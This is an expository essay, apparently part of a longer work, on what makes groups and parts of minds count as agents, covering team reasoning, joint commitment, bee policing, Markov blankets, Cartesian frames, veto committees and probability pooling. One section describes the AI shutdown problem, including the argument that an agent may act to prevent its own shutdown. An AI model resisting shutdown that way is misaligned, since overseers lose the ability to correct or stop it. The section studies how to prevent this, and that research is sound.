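Players choosing at random would pick the odd circle a third of the time. If we ask only whether the actual share was higher or lower than that, team reasoning predicted 11 of the 18 games correctly and level-k theory 12. Both were wrong about two. In the first game in the table, only two of 126 people chose the circle that would have let them coordinate. Faillo and colleagues suggest that some players don't see that picking the one unattractive-looking option can be the best plan for the pair. People were more willing to choose the odd circle when its payoffs were equal, perhaps because it is easier to do one's part in something that benefits everyone equally.

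Most of the students acted as team reasoners in some games and as level-k players in others, so the results also give little support to the idea that some people are team players and others aren't. The experiment recorded only their choices, so we have to infer their reasoning.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, had earlier run two experiments and found strong support for team reasoning in one and for level-k-style thinking in the other. In a game with four tens and a nine, large majorities in Amsterdam chose the nine, whereas players in Nottingham split almost evenly among the five options. The other tasks in the Amsterdam sessions had obvious odd ones out, which may have put players in the habit of looking for them. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, later used games in which players could still earn something if they failed to match,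 and their results favoured team reasoning.

A reminder of a common goal may also help. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot or pass it on. In *Team reasoning*, Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues (2018) found that people cooperated more when the researchers presented the game as two footballers trying to score together. They found something similar in a beer garden during the 2014 World Cup.

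### Intentions and joint commitments

To meet at a café, Ames and Bell each need to make only one decision. If they want to open a second office over the next two years, they need something that will keep them working together when one of them is tired of the project. Philosophers of joint action disagree about what that is.

Michael Bratman explains shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. Suppose two people intend to paint a house together. On his account, each intends that they paint it, and intends this to come about through the other's intention as well as her own. They also intend to follow detailed plans that mesh, meaning that the plans can all succeed together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. If one plans to paint the whole house red and the other plans to paint it blue, their plans don't mesh. They needn't agree on everything, though, so one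 may care about the colour and the other only about the cost.

The intentions interlock because each refers to the other. Bratman contrasts this with a gangster who intends that "we" go to New York and plans to do it by locking his companion in the boot of the car. The gangster intends that they both go, but not through his companion's own intention, so they don't share an intention to go.

Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves something out. If two people are out walking together and one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain. She would not be entitled to complain if a stranger who happened to be walking beside her did the same. Gilbert explains the difference by joint commitment. When people openly express their readiness for one, they together commit themselves to act, as far as possible, like a single body with a certain goal. Cole can drop her resolution to go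 running just by changing her mind, but no party to a joint commitment can cancel it alone, and each owes it to the others to do her part.

The two accounts conflict in one of Gilbert's cases. Two friends agree to hike to the top of a hill. One realises that it will be too much for him and decides to turn back halfway, but he hasn't yet told his friend. When a passer-by asks her how far they are going, she says they intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks her answer is true, because they haven't released each other from their commitment. By Bratman's conditions it is false, because one of them no longer intends that they reach the top. On Gilbert's account, they could still share the intention even if both had secretly given up.

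Bratman's account is the better one for predicting where the hikers will turn round, because their private intentions determine that. Gilbert's is more useful for predicting what happens next. The man will feel that he has to explain himself, and the woman may reproach him for not having told her.

Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these come from general moral principles, such as the principle that we shouldn't encourage people to rely on us and then let them down. If two singers performed a duet after each had warned the other that she might stop at any moment, he would still say that they shared an intention. Gilbert's account better explains cases where people act together to do wrong. If a getaway driver leaves early, the other robbers have a grievance against him, though it is hard to see how he was morally obliged to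 wait.

Neither account is meant to imply that every pair of hikers is a group agent with beliefs and goals that outlast the walk. But Gilbert's idea extends easily to larger groups, because people can jointly commit to a procedure as well as to a hike. This would explain why Bell can't cancel the firm's decision on her own when her partners outvote her, and why, if she leaves, she usually does so on terms that all of them accepted when they joined.

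### Keeping the parts in line

Cells and bees form some of the most unified groups there are without making any commitments. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry observed that, as such groups arose, things that could once reproduce independently came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies.

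In each of these transitions, natural selection may favour a part that reproduces at the expense of the whole, as a cancer cell does. Some male house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it. A male with one copy can pass it to more than 90% of his offspring, instead of the usual half, although mice that inherit two copies are often sterile or die before birth.

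Evolution can reduce such conflict by giving the parts the same interests. Most animals grow from a single fertilised egg, so their cells are almost genetically identical. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the animal's sperm or eggs carry copies of its genes. When the parts differ genetically, they may have to police one another instead.

The philosopher Samir Okasha has examined how the measure of a cluster's success changes during a transition. At first, we can measure it by the average number of offspring its members have. Once the transition is complete, the measure is how many new clusters it produces, and a body can do well by this measure even if most of its cells leave no descendants. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that we may treat an evolved organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits contribute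 to a single overall goal. The t haplotype breaks that unity because it promotes its own spread while reducing the mouse's fertility. For Okasha, then, suppressing such conflict is part of what makes it reasonable to treat an organism as an agent.

### Policing in the hive

Honeybees show how policing can arise without anyone designing it. A male bee develops from an unfertilised egg, so he has a mother but no father. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, so the colony's males could be sons of the queen or of her workers.

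By the measure biologists use here, a worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5 and to her brother, a son of the queen, 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. Two workers with the same father share all of his genes and, on average, half of the queen's, so their relatedness is 0.75. If they have different fathers, it is 0.25. If the queen mated equally with k males, two workers have the same father with probability 1/k, so their average relatedness is 0.25 + 0.5/k. A worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is half that, or 0.125 + 0.25/k.

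| Males the queen mated with (k) | Relatedness to a brother | Relatedness to the average worker's son |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.146 |

If a queen has mated with more than two males, a worker helps spread her own genes by removing another worker's egg, provided this makes room for one of the queen's. Honeybee queens typically mate with a dozen or so males, so we would expect workers to destroy one another's eggs. Each worker would still do best if she laid her own eggs and the others refrained.

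Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher tested this prediction in 1989. They placed male eggs laid by queens and by workers in colonies that had a queen. After a day, about 60 per cent of the queens' eggs were left, but only about 2 per cent of the workers'. Their other studies suggest that policing also works well in ordinary hives, where workers lay roughly 7 per cent of the male eggs but only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

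The experiment shows that workers can tell the eggs apart, but not why they remove those laid by other workers. Some biologists have suggested that workers' eggs are often less healthy and that removing them is a kind of housekeeping. Hornets also police one another's eggs, although hornet queens usually mate only once, so the relatedness argument can't fully explain policing. Policing may also benefit the colony, which gets less work done when its workers are busy laying eggs.

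Whatever its origin, policing gives other workers less reason to lay eggs, since a worker gains little if nearly all her eggs will be eaten. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of wasps and bees in 2006, and found that fewer workers tried to reproduce in species that removed workers' eggs more effectively. But the conflict of interest remains. If a honeybee colony loses its queen and can't raise another, many of the workers begin to lay eggs. The colony therefore has unity of purpose in Okasha's sense only as long as the conditions for policing last, whereas a liver cell gains nothing by reproducing even without policing.

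### Promises inside and outside

All of these mechanisms presuppose that we know who belongs to the group. For Ratnieks and Visscher the group was a hive, but the boundary of a firm is less obvious. *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)* (Burgess, 2018) offers a way to describe that boundary using promise theory, which models systems as independent agents that make promises to one another. One agent can influence another only if it makes a promise and the other promises to accept what it offers.

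Burgess calls a group of agents with a boundary around it a super-agent. Members make interior promises to each other, which hold the group together, and exterior promises to agents outside, which determine how the group deals with the rest of the world. In the law firm, the partners' promises to share profits and respect votes are interior, and a promise to file a client's claim by Friday is exterior. The members with links to the outside form the group's surface. If Cole did only research and dealt only with her partners, she would be inside the firm but not on its surface.

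A group can also make promises that none of its members makes. In Burgess's example, the atoms in a water molecule can each promise only to be hydrogen or oxygen, but together they promise to be water. Similarly, the firm may promise a client round-the-clock cover although each partner needs to sleep. Burgess would say that a client who looked closely enough to see the separate partners would find a rota instead of a single promise of cover.

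But promise theory doesn't determine where the boundary has to go. Burgess grants that an observer could draw a line round any collection of agents and call it a super-agent. If we include Dunn, the investigator, his promise to report on the witness is interior, and if we leave him out, it is exterior. We can at least check whether a boundary contains any interior promises. One drawn round two strangers on different continents would contain none, because they have made no promises to each other.

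### Markov blankets

A second way of defining a boundary uses probabilities. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the values of these variables, learning more about one side doesn't help us predict the other. A submarine roughly fits this definition, because its crew learn about the sea only through instruments and affect it only through the engines, rudder and other controls. If we already have all the readings and control settings, we can't learn anything more about the sea by listening to the crew. The instrument readings are the blanket's sensory states, and the control settings are its active states.

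According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, we can describe any system that maintains such a boundary as if it were reducing its surprise. The surprise of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the system's model of the world assigned to it. An observation with a probability of 0.8 has a surprise of 0.22, and one with a probability of 0.2 has a surprise of 1.61. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory uses free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. The system can reduce free energy by improving its beliefs or by acting so that it observes what its model leads it to expect. Active inference, the theory of behaviour based on this principle, treats preferences as expectations of this kind, so a person who prefers to be warm "expects" warmth and puts on a coat.

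If a group has a Markov blanket, the same theory should apply to the group. But nobody has written down the group's model of the world. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) estimate this model from the group's behaviour, as a psychologist might with a human subject, and then compare it with the members' models.

Their simulated group plays a gambling machine with three arms. The outcome that the group's members usually prefer comes up 80 per cent of the time on one arm and 20 per cent of the time on each of the other two. A sensory agent passes each outcome to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, which each vote for an arm. An active agent counts the votes and pulls an arm. The researchers estimate the group's action precision, a single number that measures how reliably it picks the arm that looks best, where zero means the choice is random.

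They began with identical internal agents and an active agent that picked each arm with a probability equal to its share of the vote. As expected, the group had the same precision as its members, which mainly confirms that the method works. When the members' precision varied, the group's precision was close to their average but rose more slowly than that average.

Next, the active agent always pulled the arm with the most votes, and the group became much more precise than its members. Suppose each of 100 agents votes for the best arm half the time and for each of the other two a quarter of the time. The group pulls the best arm about half the time if the active agent chooses each arm with probability equal to its share of the votes, but more than 99 per cent of the time if it always pulls the arm with the most votes. The method begins to fail at that point, because higher precision would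 not visibly change the behaviour of a group that already makes the same choice nearly every time.

In the last simulation, the members had different preferences and voted in opposite directions, and the group's estimated precision fell sharply. From outside, a group of decisive members who disagreed looked like a single indecisive agent. Waade and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in single agents, since one with no preferences behaves just like one with very low precision. The estimate therefore describes the group's behaviour but doesn't show whether noise or disagreement produced it.

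These simulations also help to show whether a boundary is enough to make a group an agent. The researchers placed the agents in a Markov blanket by hand, and this boundary was the same in the second and last simulations. It therefore can't explain why the group whose members wanted the same thing pursued a recognisable goal far more consistently than the group whose members didn't.

The simulated group also doesn't adapt. Its members start with accurate beliefs about the three arms and have no way to revise them. If someone secretly made the good arm bad, the group would keep favouring it, and its blanket would remain intact. By the standard of *Discovering Agents*, the group is no more an agent than the thermostat is. A stone also has a surface that separates inside from outside, and the free energy principle may well apply to it, but that gives us no reason to think the stone has goals.

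A group also probably doesn't need a boundary as clean as a submarine's. The firm's partners read newspapers, meet clients at parties and go home to families who know some of the clients. Because nearly all of them have their own contact with the outside world, a strict Markov blanket for the firm would have to include almost everyone in it, leaving little inside the blanket. Yet these contacts don't make the firm less of an agent. An ant colony fits the strict definition better, because many of its workers tend the brood and seldom leave the nest.

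## Dividing one agent into subagents

We can list the partners of a law firm before we ask whether the firm is an agent. With a person's mind or a trained neural network, we usually start with the whole and have to work out what parts it has, if any. Three mathematical theories define such a part. In a Cartesian frame it is something that controls some of the agent's options, in a veto committee it is a set of preferences, and in logarithmic pooling it is a probability distribution. All three let us divide the same agent in many ways.

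### Players and commitments

In Scott Garrabrant's theory, a Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environment states, and a rule that gives the outcome of each option in each state. We can write it as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway, in rain, cloud or sunshine, so her frame has two rows and three columns. Identical rows count as one option, and identical columns count as one state.

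An agent's environment can include other agents, so we can move people in or out of it. Suppose Ames and Bell meet an insurer to settle a client's claim, and each can be tough or friendly. If both are tough, the talks break down. If only Ames is tough, they get a good offer, if only Bell is tough they get a fair one, and if neither is, they get a poor one. Treated as one agent, with nothing else affecting the talks, the pair has a frame with four rows and one column. But we can also treat Ames as the agent and move Bell into her environment:

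| | Bell is tough | Bell is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Ames is tough | Talks break down | Good offer |
| Ames is friendly | Fair offer | Poor offer |

Now suppose the partners remain one agent but promise to take the same line. Their two remaining options are to both be tough, which ends the talks, or to both be friendly, which brings a poor offer. The frame still has only one column.

Ames and the matching pair each have two options. The pair can guarantee a breakdown or a poor offer, but it can never get the good offer or the fair one. All four outcomes are possible for Ames, but she can't guarantee any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues call Ames a multiplicative subagent of the team, because the team's four options are the product of her two and Bell's two. They call the matching pair an additive subagent, because adding back the options it gave up restores the original team.

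More generally, suppose the outcome depends on x, y and z, where the whole agent chooses x and y and its environment determines z. A multiplicative subagent chooses only x, and its environment determines both y and z. An additive subagent has the same environment as the whole agent but only some of the whole agent's options.

One definition covers both cases. Let the smaller agent have a set of options A and a set of environment states E, and let the larger agent have options B and environment states F. A translation is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that for every a in A and f in F, option a in state h(f) has the same outcome as option g(a) in state f. The smaller agent is a subagent of the larger one if, for every state e in E, there is a translation in which h(f) = e for some f in F. Informally, the smaller agent plays a game whose outcome is the larger agent's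 choice of option.

Ames meets this definition with one translation for each column of her table. When Bell is friendly, for example, "Ames is tough" translates into the team's option "Ames tough, Bell friendly". The matching pair needs only one translation, which leaves its two options as they are. Neither Ames nor the matching pair is a subagent of the other.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent in this sense is a player in a team that has made a commitment, though the commitment may rule out nothing, or the team may have only one player. Suppose Ames and Bell agree only that they won't both be friendly. Ames can then guarantee a fair offer by being friendly, because Bell will have to be tough. She couldn't do that before the agreement, so restricting the team has given one of its members more control.

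In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant argues for treating a footballer's relation to her team and a committed agent's relation to itself before the commitment as primarily one concept, mainly because they share a simple definition. The mathematics is neat, but few of our questions about parts have the same answer in both cases. For example, we can ask whether the firm treats Ames fairly, because she is a constituent with a career and opinions of her own. It would be odd to ask this about the matching pair, which is just Ames and Bell after they have made a promise.

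A subagent in this theory also doesn't need to have beliefs or goals. Garrabrant and colleagues hope to add probabilities and utilities later, but so far the theory only assumes that something "chooses" a row. We could draw the same kind of table for a coin, with heads and tails as the rows, even though a coin fails philosophers' tests of agency.

### Several divisions of the same options

Suppose a woman is choosing between four restaurants: a cheap and an expensive Italian one, and a cheap and an expensive Thai one. We could divide her into a subagent that picks the cuisine and another that picks the price for each cuisine. Or the first could pick the price and the second the cuisine for each price. We could even pair the cheap Italian restaurant with the expensive Thai one and let the first subagent choose between that pair and the other. Garrabrant and colleagues show that any way of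 sorting an agent's options into groups produces a division like this. The frame doesn't determine which of these divisions, if any, describes how the woman thinks.

The division also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we record only whether the insurer makes an offer, Ames and Bell can still bring about either outcome after promising to take the same approach. They can end the talks by both being tough or get an offer by both being friendly. The restricted pair and the original team are then equivalent under the theory.

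Two different agents can even be subagents of each other. In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are choosing between cake and pie, and Alice is in charge. She can pick cake, pick pie or leave it to Bob. With Bob in her environment, Alice has three options:

| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks cake | Cake | Cake |
| Alice picks pie | Pie | Pie |
| Alice leaves it to Bob | Cake | Pie |

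Alice is a subagent of the team because she is one of its players. But if she commits not to leave it to Bob, she loses the third row. The two columns then match and count as one, leaving an agent that chooses between cake and pie. The whole team has this same frame, so the team is also a subagent of Alice. We therefore can't always use the theory to tell which of two agents is the part and which is the whole.

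### A committee in which everyone has a veto

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) defines subagents by preferences instead of options. Imagine an agent that likes a pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms best and plain cheese least. It won't swap a pizza with only pepperoni for one with only mushrooms, or the reverse. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would make either swap if paid a cent.

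No single utility function describes this agent. If pepperoni had higher utility, the agent would give up mushrooms for it, and if the two had equal utility, a cent would be enough to make it swap. But a committee of two can reproduce its choices if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and each can veto any swap that makes her worse off.

| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni member | Utility for the mushroom member |
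|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap cheese for anything else, and it will swap either topping for both. It won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms, because the first member's utility would fall from 1 to 0.

Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't go round in a circle. Wentworth gives each member an axis and places every option according to the members' utilities, so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is at least as far along every axis and further along at least one. The smallest number of axes that works is called the order dimension. It is one for an agent with complete preferences and two for the pizza agent. It is finite if there are finitely many options, but infinitely many options may require infinitely many members.

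The same method works for an agent whose preferences depend on its history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. We can split "New York" into two states according to where he came from. He can't get from one of these states to the other, so he never shows a preference between them, and we can represent his choices by a committee.

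Wentworth applies this to financial markets. The order of trades affects who gets rich, which changes the preferences of the market as a whole. Traders won't give their wealth back just to restore an earlier distribution, so the market has no preference between distributions.

Wentworth suggests that such a committee also approximately describes human behaviour, which would give some theoretical support to the idea that people have competing inner parts. But the theorem shows only that a committee could have made the same choices. A woman who knows little about two cities might refuse to swap a holiday in either for one in the other because she can't compare them. We could represent her as a committee of two members with opposite preferences between the cities, although she may have no definite preference herself.

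Even if there is a committee, we can't tell from its choices who is on it. Suppose both members of the pizza committee like both toppings, but one ranks pepperoni above mushrooms and the other does the reverse. They would veto the same swaps as before. Adding a third member who values the two toppings equally wouldn't change the committee's choices either, because any swap that leaves her worse off also leaves at least one of the others worse off.

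Wentworth left uncertainty for later, but the economist Robert Nau had already dealt with it. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau 2006) represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a convex set of expected utilities. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. So if we count each utility in the set as a subagent, an agent with two different subagents has infinitely many.

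### A contract between John and David

Wentworth later changed his mind about veto committees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee can often do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
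| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up that veto, some of their mushroom pizzas could in effect become pepperoni pizzas.

Whether that helps them both depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they expect that over a few years there will be 100 evenings when they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and 200 when they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David would gain 2 on each of the 100 evenings and lose 1 on each of the 200. His gains and losses would cancel out, so he would have no reason to sign.

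They can fix this by tossing a coin when they sign. John gives up his veto for good, but David gives up his only if the coin lands heads. On average, 100 mushroom pizzas then become anchovy and 100 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so they eat as much anchovy as before, 100 fewer mushroom pizzas and 100 more pepperoni. John and David each expect to gain 100.

After the toss, a single utility function describes the pair's choices. If the coin lands heads, they rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If it lands tails, they still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or vice versa, but we can give those two the same utility without contradicting any of their other choices. Wentworth and Lorell treat such ties as harmless because they can assume the agent needs a small incentive to trade. They conclude that a committee has a reason to turn itself into a single utility maximiser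 whenever it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of these and a third.

This would also apply to markets. Most economists say that no single utility function describes a real market. Wentworth and Lorell point out that, if so, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts. That is a reasonable challenge, but such contracts may not exist because they would cost too much to write or enforce. Wentworth and Lorell say that their argument isn't fully rigorous. It assumes that John and David have the same beliefs about future offers, and that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

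### In defence of incomplete preferences

The dispute matters for AI safety because of the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI system that lets people turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's argument that, under certain assumptions about its preferences and planning, an agent will prevent its own shutdown if it thinks it can do more good while running, and will cause its shutdown if it thinks the opposite. Thornley's proposed solution relies on incomplete preferences, so that the agent has no preference between being shut down earlier and later. If agents always had a reason to complete their preferences, this solution might not last.

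In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The best-known theorem on the subject, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One of these axioms is completeness, so the theorem can't show that preferences ought to be complete.

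In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that an agent can avoid the loss by planning ahead. Under what he calls the Caprice Rule, the agent never follows one sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. If John and David know that an offer of anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, keeping the mushroom pizza breaks the rule, because they could get pepperoni instead. They should therefore accept the anchovy.

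This solves the problem better for one agent than for two people. The rule allows John and David to stop at anchovy, which would leave John with 1 instead of the 2 he started with. He therefore needs some assurance that David will go on to accept the pepperoni, and such an agreement is itself a contract. A single agent with both sets of tastes can form a plan instead.

Wentworth objected that we rarely know which offers will come later. Thornley answered that the agent can use probabilities. If there is a 60 per cent chance that pepperoni will follow, accepting the anchovy and then trading it for pepperoni if offered is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 to John, more than the 2 he gets from mushroom. David also gains, so they should accept. At 40 per cent, the plan is worth only 1.8 to John, so he would rather keep the mushroom, though David would still prefer to accept the anchovy.

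Another commenter thought that keeping the mushroom would still be a mistake at 40 per cent. Accepting the anchovy would sometimes lead to pepperoni, which both like better than mushroom, and otherwise to anchovy, which the pair doesn't rank below mushroom. Thornley replied that a rule against this supposed mistake would make the agent's preferences go round in a circle. We can see why by letting the roll of a die choose the topping:

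| Roll | First menu | Second menu | Third menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| 3 or 4 | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| 5 or 6 | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

By the commenter's standard, the first menu beats the second, because the pair prefers the first menu's topping if the roll is 1 or 2 and has no preference between the two toppings on any other roll. For the same reason, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Yet all three menus give each topping a one-third chance.

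Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends the defence by proposing a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from then on and picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty.

Petersen argues that an agent with incomplete preferences need not gradually come to behave as if they were complete. In Petersen's example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it could just as well have set off towards the water, so its walk doesn't show that it ever preferred hay. If the agent is unaware of some of its future choices, new options may lead it to complete some of its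 preferences, but in the cases Petersen analyses, they never become fully complete.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists already accept that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Thornley and Petersen make a good case that an agent that plans ahead can avoid a bad bargain without completing its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is more convincing for an agent that doesn't plan but has a designer who does, since the designer can build the contract into the agent. Natural selection or neural network training might have the same effect. But a designer who wants an AI system to accept being shut down may have good reason to leave its preferences incomplete.

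### Pooling probabilities

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution represents both what the agent expects and what it favours. Suppose Ames has a sandwich for lunch 90 per cent of the time, soup 9 per cent and salad 1 per cent. In this model she is the distribution (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), and her utility from an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability she gives it. Lee and colleagues choose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text.

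Several agents P₁, …, Pₙ form a larger agent P through logarithmic pooling. Their weights β₁, …, βₙ aren't negative and add up to 1, and the larger agent gives each outcome o the probability

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and then turning the result back into probabilities. Linear pooling instead takes the weighted average of the probabilities, β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o).

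To find out whether a member benefits from joining, Lee and colleagues calculate its welfare gap:

Δᵢ = (average of log Pᵢ(o) when o follows P) − (average of log Pᵢ(o) when o follows Pᵢ)

The gap is positive if the member's expected utility is higher when the group's distribution determines the outcome than when its own does.

Suppose Bell likes sandwiches as much as Ames does but prefers salad to soup, so her distribution is (0.9, 0.01, 0.09). With equal weights, we multiply their probabilities for each lunch and take the square root, which gives 0.9, 0.03 and 0.03. These add up to 0.96, so we divide each by 0.96 to get about (0.938, 0.031, 0.031). Ames's expected utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318, and Bell's rises by the same amount.

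If their preferences are weaker, pooling hurts them both. Suppose Ames is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Bell is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The pool is about (0.505, 0.247, 0.247), and each loses about 0.017. In both examples, pooling lowers Ames's probability of soup by 5 or 6 percentage points. She loses in this one because about nine tenths of that goes to salad, which she likes least, whereas in the first example nearly two thirds went to sandwiches, which she likes best.

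A useful identity for the welfare gap makes this more exact:

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and measures how much the group's distribution differs from the member's. A member can therefore gain only if the group's distribution is less spread out than hers, by enough to offset the difference between the two.

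This explains why linear pooling can't benefit some members without harming others. An average of several distributions is at least as spread out as those distributions are on average, so the members' weighted average gain can't be positive. It is negative unless all the members' distributions are identical. In the first lunch example, linear pooling gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and Ames and Bell each lose about 0.088. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random, since a member may suffer badly if the dictator has opposite tastes.

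Logarithmic pooling can't benefit everyone either if there are only two outcomes. The pool's probability for each outcome then lies between the members' probabilities. If two members favour the same outcome, the pool makes it less likely than the keener one would alone, and if they favour different outcomes, each member's favourite becomes less likely. With three or more outcomes, disagreements about the less popular ones can partly cancel, as they did over soup and salad. But Lee and colleagues prove that some sets of agents can't all benefit, whatever weights they are given.

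Even when everyone gains, the gain may not come from cooperation. In the first example, Ames could gain about 0.25 without Bell's help by having a sandwich every day. A member scores higher on this measure when she becomes more decided about what she already likes best, so a positive welfare gap is weak evidence that two parts need each other.

### Many ways to split a distribution

Logarithmic pooling puts almost no limit on how we divide an agent. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance is the pool of two, three or any larger number of components, all different from one another and from the whole. For example, a woman who has a sandwich half the time and soup or salad a quarter of the time each could be an equal pool of either of these pairs:

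| | Sandwich | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup lover | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Salad lover | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| | | | |
| Sandwich lover | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Sandwich avoider | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

She would eat the same lunches whether her parts agree about sandwiches and disagree about the rest, as in the first division, or disagree only about sandwiches, as in the second.

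We can even choose some components in advance, however little they resemble the whole agent, and then find others that make the pool match it. Someone convinced that a friendly person has a violent part could therefore always produce a division that includes one, as long as the person has a nonzero chance of taking each action in the model.

Requiring every part to benefit wouldn't solve this. The pool of Ames and Bell in the first lunch example, about (0.938, 0.031, 0.031), is also the pool of (0.876, 0.117, 0.007) and (0.876, 0.007, 0.117). Each of these gains about 0.058, more than Ames or Bell does. Small changes to such a division leave all the gains positive, so infinitely many divisions benefit every part.

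An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses. Suppose Ames, at (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), is an equal pool of a part that insists on sandwiches, at about (0.964, 0.032, 0.004), and a more flexible part, at (0.75, 0.225, 0.025). If these two parts replace Ames, each with half her weight, the pool with Bell doesn't change. Ames gains 0.04 from the pool and her flexible part gains about 0.21, but the part that insists on sandwiches loses about 0.15.

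Lee and colleagues apply their theory to language models, calling a benevolent persona "Luigi" and its hostile opposite "Waluigi". They prove that if Luigi's weight rises by enough while the model's behaviour stays nearly the same, other components must offset the change. Either some component that pulls against Luigi gains weight, or components that pull the same way lose it. They say the names are only heuristic labels for components or directions in the probability model. The components needn't correspond to a recognisable persona or to any particular circuit in the network, so evidence that language models have personas has to come from elsewhere.

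### Inferring the parts from behaviour

Behaviour can rule out some divisions. The pizza agent's choices don't fit any single utility function, so a committee that reproduces them needs at least two members. This shows that at least two rankings are needed, but it doesn't show that each ranking belongs to a separate agent.

A division of an agent into subagents can be real even if other divisions also fit. Twelve is both three times four and two times six, but if we look in a particular carton of a dozen eggs, we may well find two rows of six. John and David are real parts of their pizza committee because each has a body, a memory and a life apart from the other, and we knew that before we saw any of their swaps.

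When the parts can't exist separately, we may still learn which division is right by intervening on them. Suppose we could suppress one component of the woman who eats sandwiches half the time, leaving the other in control. If her parts are a soup lover and a salad lover, suppressing the first would make her have salad 44 per cent of the time and soup only 11 per cent. If they are a sandwich lover and a sandwich avoider, suppressing the first would make her have soup and salad equally often, and sandwiches only a quarter of the time. If no intervention inside her has either effect, both divisions may just be ways of writing the same probabilities.

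Wentworth imagines an AI system that could one day use a complete scan of a human brain to work out what the person wants. It might find one part that optimises a single utility function, or several that pursue different ones and negotiate. Wentworth would bet that the second is closer to the truth. That prediction about the brain may be right, but the theorem about committees would still hold if the scan found only one such part.

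## Processes an agent delegates to

An agent's delegates are usually easier to find than the parts of a mind, because somebody hired, instructed or built them. The law firm, for example, has a contract with Dunn, the private investigator, and a folder of his reports, whereas finding out whether a mind has parts may take a complete brain scan. Finding a delegate is easier than telling whether it will keep serving its principal when plans change, and whether its actions count as the principal's own.

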